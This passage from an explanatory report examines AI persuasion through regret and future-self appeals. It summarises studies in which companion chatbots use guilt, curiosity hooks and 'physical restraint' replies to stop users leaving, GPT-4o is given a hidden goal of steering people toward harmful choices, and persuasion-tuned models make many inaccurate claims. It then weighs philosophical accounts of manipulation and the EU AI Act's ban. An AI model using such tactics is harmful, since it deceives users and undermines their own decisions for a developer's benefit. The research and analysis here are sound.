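|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29% | 26% | 42% | 32% | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44% | 43% | 46% | 41% | 53% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 68% | 69% | 69% | 65% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 19% | 23% | 17% | 30% |

The figures for GPT-4o are approximate averages, calculated from its published results on four topics.

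Warning of regret worked about as well as using no strategy, and it ranked seventh out of eleven on each of the first three models. It beat sound reasoning by two to four points on three of the four models, but the comparison was unfair to reasoning because every statement was false, so there was no good evidence to support it. The instructions for all eleven strategies also called for an "emotionally effective" message, so even the reasoned arguments were supposed to appeal to feelings.

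The experiment was also biased against the regret strategy. Few people would regret believing that Eugen Roth worked in Munich, and a language model completing a sentence has no later life in which it could regret its answer. The results on one topic fit this explanation. About 160 of the statements concerned daily life, including products and education, where regret is more plausible. On these statements, the regret strategy beat no strategy by 4 to 7 percentage points on three of the four models. But that difference amounts to only 6 to 12 statements per model, so it could be due to chance.

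When models could use any strategy, they rarely used this one. By GPT-4o's classification, it appeared in 0.6 per cent of LLaMA's messages and 5.8 per cent of GPT-4o's own. Ju and colleagues then trained the three smaller models on examples of successful and failed messages, but this barely changed how often they used the strategy. Qwen's use, for example, rose from 3.1 to 3.7 per cent. Training a model to persuade people about their own lives might produce a different result.

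### Chatbots that don't want you to leave

The best evidence on fear of missing out comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these chatbots say when a user tries to leave. Many of the apps make money from advertising or subscriptions, so their owners benefit when users stay longer.

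The researchers tested six apps by saying goodbye 200 times on each. The abstract calls these 1,200 farewells real, but GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user would miss by leaving
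- implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

According to the abstract, the apps used at least one of these tactics in 37 per cent of farewells. An earlier version of the paper gave 43 per cent, probably because the researchers counted different apps. PolyBuzz used a tactic in 118 of its 200 replies, Talkie in 114, Replika in 62, Character.ai in 53 and Chai in 27. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The first five apps used a tactic in 374 of 1,000 replies, or 37 per cent. Without Chai, the share is 43 per cent, which may be where the earlier figure came from. Across all six apps, it is 31 per cent.

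These figures don't measure how often real users encounter the tactics, because the researchers gave every app equal weight regardless of how many people use it, and many users never say goodbye. The researchers also looked at real conversations from Cleverbot (an older chatbot), Flourish and an earlier study. Between 12 and 23 per cent included a farewell, though the share was higher in long conversations.

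De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 3,458 US adults (the abstract gives 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot named Jessie. They then had to send a farewell, and Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. After that, they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

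| Jessie's reply | Further messages per person | Further time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Leaving would hurt the chatbot | 0.93 | 42 |

All five replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. The reply that worked best hinted that the user would miss something: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."

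This is the source of the claim, repeated in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that such tactics can increase engagement after a goodbye up to 14-fold. The increase from 0.23 to 3.60 messages is a little over 14 times the starting figure, which is tiny because most people who received a friendly goodbye just left. In absolute terms, the hint gained about three short messages and 82 seconds per person.

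Some of that gain may have little to do with emotion. The friendly goodbye closed the conversation, while users who got the hint had to write back to hear the rest. Many people would reply "What is it?" to anyone who spoke like that. A better comparison would have been a reply that also invited an answer but had no emotional pull, such as a question about when the user would be back. The experiment also told participants to say goodbye, so they may have been easier to keep than people who had decided to leave on their own.

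The hint's effect did not depend on a close relationship with the chatbot. In the second experiment, 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes first, and the length made no clear difference. In the third, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 74 after the physical restraint, 70 after the claim that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 43 after the hint, about the same as the 46 for a neutral goodbye. People still rated the hint as more manipulative than the goodbye. A company that tested these replies would therefore have a commercial reason to keep the hint and drop the other two.

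People may be able to defend themselves by recognizing the manipulation. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announces a talk by De Freitas on this research, states that users who see the intent to manipulate respond less to their curiosity.

### Curiosity, guilt and regret

After the first experiment, participants rated how curious, guilty and angry they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had enjoyed the prospect of chatting more. Curiosity accounted for part of the hint's effect. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after each of the five replies, mostly because people wrote back to complain or correct the chatbot. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

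The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, and asked about feelings only after people had stopped chatting. Someone who had stayed to hear the "one more thing" might well conclude that she had been curious. The transcripts offer some independent support. The researchers read about 50 conversations in which people had answered the hint, and all of them showed curiosity.

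The hint worked because it made people curious, which is very different from making them anticipate regret. A user can satisfy her curiosity at once by staying, while a regret appeal asks her to imagine a feeling that may come years later. Curiosity and anticipated regret can also push people toward opposite choices. In the experiments on regret theory, people often chose the option that kept them from finding out what they had missed. By that logic, a user who closes the app has little regret to fear, because she will never find out what the chatbot would have said.

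Guilt appeals also differ from regret appeals in that they concern harm to someone else, as in the reply "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", while regret appeals usually concern harm to the user herself. One of the three questions about guilt did ask whether people felt "remorse, regret" about trying to end the conversation, but it measured regret over something they had just done rather than regret they expected to feel later. The lack of an effect is therefore weak evidence about regret appeals. De Freitas and colleagues also point out that guilt may need a closer relationship than people can form in 15 minutes. A user who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might react differently.

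If the 24-year-old were about to close the chat, an assistant could tell her there was one thing about graduate school nobody had mentioned to her. She would probably stay to hear it, but an extra minute of chatting would be weak evidence that she would apply.

### Giving a model a list of tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, measured choices instead of time. They asked 233 people to imagine themselves in three situations. About half were given purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and the rest were given emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated all four options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

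One version of GPT-4o tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of steering people to a particular harmful option and was told it would get 100 points for succeeding. A third had the same goal and a list of eleven manipulative tactics from the psychological literature, including flattery, false urgency and guilt. The table shows the share of decisions in which people switched to a harmful option, either from the good one or from another harmful one.

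| Decisions | Helpful version | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 per cent for the first two purchase figures. The figures above come from the detailed results, where the shares for all outcomes add up to 100 per cent.

The list of tactics made no visible difference. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm, and their results support this. Emotional tactics may still matter, because the version without the list could use them too. Its instructions were to consider the user's emotions and the weaknesses that might come with their personality before choosing a strategy. GPT-4o's training already covers flattery and guilt, so the list may have added nothing.

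The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Each group made only 111 to 123 decisions of each kind. The list could have raised or lowered the share of harmful choices by more than 10 percentage points without the study reliably detecting it, even if every decision had come from a different person. Each person made three decisions, so the uncertainty is greater than that.

Two of the tactics involve predictions about future feelings. "Pleasure induction" encourages people to think how happy an option will make them. The version of the model with the list used this tactic most, in 30 per cent of its messages about purchases and 46 per cent of those about emotional problems. It used guilt trips in only 2 and 5 per cent. The example given for a guilt trip, which says it would be a shame to lose an offer because of one's budget, is close to a regret appeal. Sabour and colleagues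 didn't test any tactic separately, so how often the model used each one doesn't show which ones worked.

Giving the model a list of tactics may have made its influence easier to notice. When people commented on the conversations about purchases, 29 per cent of those who talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of influence, compared with 13 per cent for the version with only a hidden goal. With 38 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Most people in both groups still called the assistant helpful.

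### What happens when a model is told to use facts

The largest experiments on AI persuasion tested factual argument directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions.

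The basic instruction, which told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, moved people 8.3 points towards the model's position, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, more than any other. The next best was about 1.4 points better than the basic instruction. Two methods that draw on psychology did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask people about their experiences and listen without judging.

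Using personal information about the listener added 0.4 points on average, and none of the three ways of using it added more than 1 point. So filling a conversation with facts changes political opinions more than tailoring it to the listener does.

Many of the "facts" the models provided were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims that could be checked, whether or not they were true. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, and only 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 per cent were accurate. The instruction to use information therefore led to nine or ten inaccurate claims in a typical conversation, compared with about two otherwise.

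The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about these conversations, such as how well prepared the model sounded, could explain part of the pattern.

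A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. But the researchers measured opinions about public policy, not what people did. Someone who has never thought about rail fares may change her mind after hearing ten new claims about them. The 24-year-old has probably been thinking about graduate school for months, and part of what she needs to know is how she would feel about each life. She can't learn that from salary figures. Facts could therefore have less influence on a decision like hers, and appeals to future feelings more.

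### Keeping the facts the same

The main results of these experiments don't include a regret appeal, and most of the comparisons changed several things at once. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating one kind of appeal. In it, 336 US adults discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots, which all drew on the same accurate information. One chatbot presented it neutrally, another appealed to people's values to argue for spending less, and the third appealed to their values to argue for spending more.

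People's preferences moved toward the position their chatbot argued for, compared with those of people who talked to the neutral one, but some people moved the other way. About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that argued for cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases, often by taking a stronger version of their original position. The researchers excluded 178 of their 514 recruits, including those who sent too few messages. If people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to give up, the study would have missed some of the resistance.

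A regret appeal could divide people in the same way. "You will regret not applying" might persuade someone who already fears a dull career and annoy someone who is proud of earning her own living. The average effect could then be close to zero even if the appeal changed many individual decisions. Researchers would need to look at whose decisions changed and in which direction, and to choose the groups in advance to avoid finding a pattern by chance.

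Making many factual claims is the best-supported way for an AI system to change someone's opinion. No comparable evidence supports using regret. In the only direct test, it did no better than having no strategy, and regret questions sent by post barely changed what people did. Researchers at Google DeepMind also found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Fear of missing out is clearly effective at keeping people in a conversation, but that is much easier than changing a decision.

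An assistant can combine regret with facts. It could tell the 24-year-old that most people who turned down graduate school wished they had gone, and give the percentage. This would be useful evidence about her own future if the figure were true and the people were like her, but she would have trouble telling it from a figure the model had invented.

None of the studies described here ran the experiment needed to measure how much a warning about regret adds to an AI system's persuasiveness. In that experiment, people facing the same real decision would talk to the same assistant and get the same facts, but a randomly chosen group would also be warned about regret. Another group would get an equally long and emotional message that didn't mention regret, to test whether any strong emotion would have the same effect. The researchers would then check an official record, such as whether the university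 had received an application, instead of asking people what they planned to do.

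## When does an appeal to a future self or to regret become manipulation?

A message can change someone's mind without manipulating them. If a doctor truthfully tells a smoker that most people who quit wish they had done it sooner, the smoker learns something useful. Experiments can measure how much a regret appeal influences people, but judging whether it is fair also requires asking whether it gives them a good reason to act. That depends on whether how someone will feel later is a reason to act now.

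### Should she apply because she will be glad?

People often decide to do something because they expect to be glad they did. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes her own choice between working on a philosophy paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, meaning that she would prefer having worked to having gone to the film, whatever her mood. She thinks this was good reasoning because things really would go better if she worked, which was both why she should do it and why she would be glad.

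Harman's argument is harder to make about a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited, because a later pregnancy would have produced a different child. Harman argues that being glad she had the child will be reasonable, but that this gives the girl no reason to conceive now. Her love for the child will later justify her preference for having had it, but she doesn't have that child yet, and her life would go much better if she waited.

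The mistake is to accept the plausible principle that if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and to be no worse at judging by then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, since beliefs always aim at the truth. But what people can reasonably prefer changes over time, because they come to love people they hadn't met and to value traits they didn't have.

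Careers can change people in this way too. Harman imagines joining the army reserves in peacetime. She likes her tendency to challenge authority, but the army would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value those changes. She would be glad she had joined, but she doesn't think this is a good reason to join.

In many such cases, people would be glad either way. If the girl waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and be glad she waited, so her future gladness supports both choices, even though one is much worse for her. People also shouldn't simply pick the choice they would be gladder about. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family worse off, but she would love that child so much that she would be gladder to have had it than to have been prudent.

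The 24-year-old is in a similar position. If she goes to graduate school, by 54 she may have a profession, close friends and perhaps a partner because of that choice, and she won't want to swap them for a life she never led. If she takes the job, she may feel the same about the people and work it brought her.

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) is also wary of testimony from people whom a choice has changed. *Becoming a Vampire* asks readers to imagine that all their friends have become vampires and love it. The friends urge them to do the same, but add that no human can understand what it is like. Paul thinks it would be unwise to rely on the friends' word alone, because the friends now have the preferences of vampires.

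Real decisions can have the same structure. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, defines a *transformative experience* as one that teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and that permanently changes what they care about. Her possible examples include going to college and becoming a lawyer. She argues that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each life and picking the one they would like better. Friends and experts can describe what the experience was like for them, but not what it will be like for someone else. She suggests that people choose based on whether they want to discover who they will become.

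The language model behind a simulated older self hasn't lived the user's future life, so it can't give the first-hand account it appears to offer of what that life will be like for them. Paul thinks nobody can have such an account in advance.

Graduate school may not be fully transformative for the 24-year-old, who has presumably been a student before. According to *Transformative Experience*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the same kind of event may transform one person and not another. The job might be more transformative for her.

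### How much can a happy older self tell her?

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds of a claim, so it can be used to calculate how much weight an older self's testimony deserves. Here the claim is that graduate school is the better choice for the 24-year-old, and the evidence is that an older woman who was just like her at 24 and went to graduate school says she is glad she did.

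new odds = old odds × P(glad | graduate school was better) / P(glad | the job was better)

Each *P* is the probability that the older woman would say she was glad if that option had been the better one for her. The fraction is called the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose people grow so attached to their lives that a woman of 54 would say she was glad with probability 0.9 on either path, whether or not it had been the better one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the odds don't change. If the 24-year-old thought there was a 50 per cent chance that graduate school was better, she should still think so.

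Attachment may be weaker than that. In the second and third rows of this table, someone is glad with probability 0.9 if she took the better path and 0.6 if she took the worse one. All the figures are invented.

| Who is speaking | What she says | Probability if graduate school was better | Probability if the job was better | Likelihood ratio | New chance that graduate school is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
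| Real graduate, fully attached to her path | "I'm glad I went" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| Real graduate, partly attached | "I'm glad I went" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Real woman who took the job, partly attached | "I wish I had applied" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 80% |
| Simulated older self with a fixed script | Either of these | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Real regret is stronger evidence than real gladness in this example because it is rarer. The 80 per cent is probably too high, because people also romanticise the options they didn't choose, which would make regret more common even among those who chose well.

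A developer who instructs a model to make every future good belongs in the last row by design. Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave their system this instruction, so the simulated older selves would have sounded content whichever option a participant named. An older self instructed to voice regret would be no more informative, but it would sound like the woman in the third row, whose regret is worth listening to.

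Participants in that experiment seem to have valued this kind of testimony. They rated their older selves highest on the reasoning and the concrete achievements (5.85 on average) and lowest on the emotional side (5.01). The model would have invented an equally good list of achievements for the other option, so the list isn't evidence about how a career would go, even though it sounds like it.

The conversation can still provide information that would be just as useful from any other source. For example, the older self might mention, as a leaflet could, that some courses pay their students a salary, and the 24-year-old can then look up whether hers does.

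### When a forecast of regret is good evidence

Even so, people may be able to learn from the regrets of others, as Harman (2015) argues against Paul in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*. She imagines a box that many people have opened. They say the experience was unlike anything they had anticipated, but all of them are glad they opened it, and they seem to be living more fulfilling lives. Someone who hears this has good reason to open the box without knowing what the experience will be like. Paul replies in *Transformative Experience* that this person isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like, and that people need to judge the value of such personal choices for themselves.

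Attachment can distort testimony, so Harman recommends asking people why they are glad. If a mother's main reason is that she wouldn't otherwise have had her son, her gladness is poor evidence about whether having children makes life better. If she has thought about what she gained, what she gave up and what else she might have done, her judgment deserves more trust. The 24-year-old could put the same questions to people who went to graduate school and people who didn't. A simulated older self would answer just as fluently without having given anything up.

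Surveys can collect such judgments from many more people, but a regret rate is most useful alongside the rate for the alternative. Suppose 6 per cent of patients who had an operation regret it, while 30 per cent of those who declined it regret that choice. If patients in both groups tend to become attached to their choices, attachment alone can't explain the gap, so a new patient has some reason to have the operation. If both rates were 6 per cent, the low regret rate would be no argument for the operation, although a surgeon could truthfully advertise it.

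Even a large gap isn't conclusive. Harman leaves open whether people should do something if they would be glad to have done it and would regret not doing it. People can reasonably become attached to the results of a bad choice, and they might also reasonably become averse to the results of a good one.

The people in the survey may also differ from the person deciding. *Transformative Experience* describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss that uses childbirth as an example. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one can't treat 50 per cent as her own chance. Similarly, 30 per cent of people who turned down graduate school might regret it, but only 10 per cent of those who would have had to borrow the fees. If the 24-year-old would have to borrow, an assistant that quotes her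 the 30 per cent is giving her an accurate figure that doesn't apply to people in her position.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher in this debate, accepts that choices change people's preferences and proposes giving weight to both the present and the future ones. A simplified version, again with invented figures, shows how this might work for the 24-year-old:

| Option | Her rating now | Her rating later, if she chooses it |
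|---|---|---|
| Graduate school | 4 | 9 |
| Job | 6 | 8 |

If the two ratings count equally, graduate school scores 6.5 and the job scores 7, so she should take the job. If her present rating counts for a quarter of the score, graduate school scores 7.75 and the job 7.5, so she should apply. An appeal that made her future self seem more important could therefore reverse her decision without giving her any new information about either option.

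Paul has two objections to Pettigrew's approach, which the encyclopedia entry also describes. The approach treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests she has to balance, and it assumes that the selves' ratings are comparable. A 9 from someone who learned to love research in graduate school may not be on the same scale as a 6 from someone who has never tried it.

Future satisfaction is also a common test of whether influencing people was good for them. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) examine the idea that a legal intervention helps people if it leaves them better off by their own judgment. They argue that this test gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever option they chose. So if a university steered thousands of people into its courses and most were glad years later, their satisfaction would not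 show that the university had done them any good.

### What makes influence manipulative?

Philosophers broadly agree that manipulation differs from coercion, which restricts people's options, and from giving people good reasons, but they disagree about how to characterize the kinds of influence between those two.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, in which the manipulator exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions without that person realising it. This explains why a secret payment from a university would matter so much. But some manipulation is open. If a mother sobs whenever her son mentions moving abroad, he may know exactly what she is doing and stay at home anyway. The companion chatbot's message to departing users, "I exist solely for you", was an equally open appeal to stay.

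On Robert Noggle's view, which Akbulut and colleagues draw on, manipulation works by inducing a "faulty mental state" in the target, such as a false belief or an emotion out of proportion to its cause. The sobbing mother manipulates her son if she makes him feel guiltier than he should. A regret appeal would be manipulative if it made someone fear regret more than the evidence warrants. This is a risk because people often overestimate how much regret they will feel.

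This account needs a standard for how much fear is appropriate. Doctors can supply one for a bowel screening test, but nobody knows how much regret the 24-year-old should expect from a choice that will change what she values, so it is hard to say when her fear is excessive. False certainty is easier to identify, because an assistant that says "you will" when it can only guess has misstated its evidence, regardless of how she later feels.

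Michael Klenk treats carelessness as the main sign of manipulation. A manipulator wants a certain effect and doesn't care whether the method shows the target her reasons for acting. The method doesn't have to be hidden or leave her with a false belief. This definition fits an AI system that a company has trained or instructed to raise sales, because the company will keep whatever wording works, true or not. However, the definition seems to cover too much. A waiter who smiles to get a bigger tip isn't trying to show customers their reasons for tipping, but few people would call him a manipulator.

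Cass Sunstein (2025) defines manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. This definition captures what seems wrong with many sales tactics, including some that involve no outright lie. It also clarifies disputes about whether an aged, talking portrait is manipulative, but it doesn't settle them, because people who disagree about that will probably also disagree about whether the portrait respects the user's capacity to reflect.

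El-Sayed and colleagues separate two kinds of harm, a distinction Akbulut and colleagues later used to design their experiments. *Process harm* comes from undermining a person's reasoning, and it occurs even if the attempt fails. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does and the change is against their interests. The distinction is useful because a company can't excuse its methods by pointing to good results. But measuring outcome harm requires knowing whether the person ended up worse off, and for transformative choices their own later judgment may not settle that. Akbulut and colleagues also describe manipulation as deliberate, and it is unclear how that applies to a language model, since the intention may belong to the company that instructed it or to nobody.

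### Five ways to influence the 24-year-old

The table applies these accounts to five things an assistant might do, assuming that the regret rates in the first row are accurate and come from people in her situation, and that the university in the last row keeps its payment secret. The last column covers only process harm, because any of the five could turn out well or badly for her.

| What the assistant does | Hidden influence? (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty mental state? (Noggle) | Careless about her reasons? (Klenk) | Disrespectful trickery? (Sunstein) | Process harm? (El-Sayed and colleagues) |
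|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives sourced regret rates for both options | No | No | No | No | No |
| Says "You will regret not applying" without evidence | No | Yes, if she believes it | Depends on why it says so | Borderline | Probably |
| Simulates both paths at her request and labels them as fiction | No | Unlikely | No | No | No |
| Simulates only graduate school | Depends on what she knows | Likely | Depends on why it leaves out the job | Borderline | Probably |
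| Simulates only graduate school because a university pays for it | Yes | Likely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five accounts permit an assistant to cite sourced regret rates, but it matters whether it gives the rates for both choices. Suppose 30 per cent of people who turned down graduate school regret it, and 35 per cent of those who went regret going. An assistant that mentions only the first figure says nothing false but leaves the user with a false impression. Noggle's account would count that message as manipulative. So would the hidden-influence account if the user had no way of knowing that the assistant had left out the second figure.

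The accounts disagree most about the unsupported warning. She can see that the assistant is pressing her to apply, so the influence isn't hidden unless the assistant has a secret goal. But the assistant expresses a certainty that nobody could have, and if she believes the warning, the assistant has caused her to make a mistake. On Klenk's account, a transcript wouldn't show whether the warning was manipulative, because the same words could be innocent from an old friend who has watched her turn down every risk and wants her to notice the pattern, but would be manipulative from a chatbot whose developer kept the line because it raised applications.

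If she asks for simulations of both paths and the assistant labels them clearly, none of the accounts gives much reason to object. The two older selves aren't evidence about which path is better, but together they don't favour either option. They can still mislead her about risk. If both women of 54 are prosperous and content, she may forget that she could also fail the course or lose the job. An assistant could reduce this problem by including some disappointment in both lives.

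The missing comparison matters more when a system shows only one path. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that systems show several paths by default and tell users when they show only one. Their experiment was too small to show whether a single older self steers people, but an attempt to steer them can be manipulative even if it fails.

All the accounts object to the simulation that is secretly paid for. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which a careers app partners with certain employers or institutions and creates more vivid future selves for the careers they offer. Users might feel that they had decided for themselves. The researchers think this influence would be especially hard to detect or resist because it comes through the user's own face, voice and values.

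If the 24-year-old enrols, loves the course and is glad at 54, the outcome may not have harmed her. But if people would be glad whichever choice they made, her gladness doesn't show that the university chose well for her. Nor would her being miserable prove that she was manipulated, since honest advice can also turn out badly.

Noggle's account seems the most useful of the five for judging regret appeals and simulated older selves, because these typically go wrong by making a guess sound like knowledge, which they can do openly. Klenk's account adds a reason to look beyond the wording at what the system's developers rewarded. Secrecy makes both problems worse, but removing it doesn't solve them.

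### Does telling her make it acceptable?

If the university discloses its payment, most of the hidden-influence objection disappears. Klenk's objection remains, because the university still pays for whatever gets people to enrol. On Noggle's account, the prospective student makes no mistake if the disclosure leads her to discount the older self's enthusiasm accordingly, but the fault remains if she reads the notice and is just as impressed.

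Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest wording such as "This is one possible future, not a prediction", with visual cues and periodic reminders. They also want users to be able to correct an older self that doesn't seem like them. These measures help, but a "simulation" label alone isn't enough. The 24-year-old should also know that the developer told the model to make her future happy, that she could have met someone who took the job, and who is paying. Correcting the older self could even make it more misleading, because it would seem more like her without predicting her future any better.

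Asking for a simulation is a kind of consent, but only to what was requested. Someone who asks to talk with her simulated older self to help her think hasn't agreed to let a university choose what it says. Consent counts for more when the person also chooses the goal. A smoker might ask an assistant to speak as his older self and make him fear regret every time he wants a cigarette. The fear might be exaggerated, but he chose both the aim and the method and can stop it, so it would be odd to say that the assistant had wronged him.

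A persuader might instead rely on later consent, arguing that the person will thank them one day. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) examines this argument in cases where people make decisions for someone else. She discusses John Rawls's example of a psychiatrist who considers giving a patient shock therapy that will replace one of the patient's philosophical beliefs. Afterwards, the patient may endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls held that this approval wouldn't justify the treatment, because the treatment would have produced it.

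Howard thinks Rawls moves too quickly, because everyone's values have causes, and a child who comes to love music through compulsory piano lessons may have good reasons for being glad of them. But she argues that a prediction of gladness can't justify a decision if it covers only one course of action. She gives the example of an old French circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. To judge the father's decision, we would also have to ask how the son would have felt with his legs intact. By the same reasoning, the university can't justify its persuasion by saying "she'll be glad we persuaded her" unless it also asks how she would have felt if she had taken the job.

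People can also be glad of a result without endorsing how it came about. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and wins. The child may be happy with the money but not think the gamble was justified. Similarly, a graduate who loves her career could object to the way a simulated older self recruited her.

A good purpose has similar limits as a justification. A health service that exaggerates the regret of people who skipped a vaccine may prevent illness, which counts heavily in its favour. Misleading people is still a harm, though serious enough benefits might outweigh it. Usually the service could instead honestly report how many unvaccinated people fell ill and how many of them regretted skipping the vaccine. If the real figures are too weak to persuade anyone, that is a reason to doubt whether exaggeration serves people's interests.

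An appeal to future regret is easier to defend when the choice is unlikely to change what someone values. Most people who want to avoid cancer at 50 will still want to avoid it at 70, so a reminder of later regret appeals to something they already care about, as in Harman's example of the paper and the film. But a career choice may create the values the person later uses to judge it. "You'll thank me later" is therefore a weaker defence for recruiting a student than for reminding someone about a screening test.

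### Distressed users and minors

A regret appeal is more likely to leave someone with a distorted view if they are distressed. On an ordinary afternoon, the 24-year-old may see "You will regret this for the rest of your life" as an obvious exaggeration. If she is awake at three in the morning and already convinced that she has ruined her prospects, she may take it literally. Under Noggle's account, the same sentence can be manipulative in one case and not in the other, because it affects her beliefs and emotions differently. If the assistant waited until it detected that she was upset, the warning would also be manipulative under the hidden-influence account, since she probably wouldn't know why it came at that moment.

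A cheerful simulated older self might comfort someone who can't imagine getting through a bad year, but it would be reassuring her about things the system can't predict, and she might come to depend on it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that people who become emotionally attached to a simulated older self will find it harder to judge its advice independently. They didn't test whether their system caused distress, unrealistic expectations or confusion about identity, so their results can't show that it would be safe for vulnerable people.

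Consent is also weaker in a crisis. Someone who asks her simulated older self "Does it get better?" may be looking for a reason to keep going, not a simulation of one possible career. An assistant could respond to her distress without pretending to have seen her future, and leave the decision about graduate school until she is calmer.

When adults make decisions for minors, they often rely on the minors being glad later. Howard quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who called this "future-oriented consent" and compared parental decisions to a wager that the child will eventually see that they were wise. Parents have to make some of these wagers, because a six-year-old can't decide alone whether to go to school. Howard adds that parents should also consider how the child would feel about the alternatives.

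A company can't use this argument just because its user is young. Howard focuses on parents partly to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide for someone else. She imagines a girl whose parents make her take classes for a college entrance test, and asks whether the girl would be as glad if a friend's parents had forced her to take them. A company that runs a chatbot has even less authority to decide for her than the friend's parents do, and it may profit from the choice.

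Young people's values are also less settled, so anyone who influences their choices has more effect on the older self who will judge those choices. Harman's fourteen-year-old would later be sincerely glad she had her baby. An app that simulated that older self beforehand could represent her gladness accurately and still give the girl terrible advice.

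## What do laws and AI developers' own rules forbid?

A regulator has to decide whether a company broke the law, even in borderline cases that philosophers can leave open. Two cases help show how far the rules reach. In one, a companion app tells a user who is logging off that he will regret leaving. In the other, the 24-year-old talks with a simulated older self who says she is still glad she bought a €4,000 career course. The company selling the course secretly paid for the recommendation.

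### The European Union's ban

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans several practices outright, including harmful manipulation and deception (Article 5(1)(a)) and the exploitation of certain vulnerable people (Article 5(1)(b)). Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment delayed other obligations but did not roll back anything already in force.

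The European Commission explains how it reads these bans in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system that employs a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The resulting decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A regulator must prove all of these conditions and a plausible causal link between them. The European Commission wants regulators to read the conditions narrowly because the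 fines are high.

### Is a regret appeal a banned technique?

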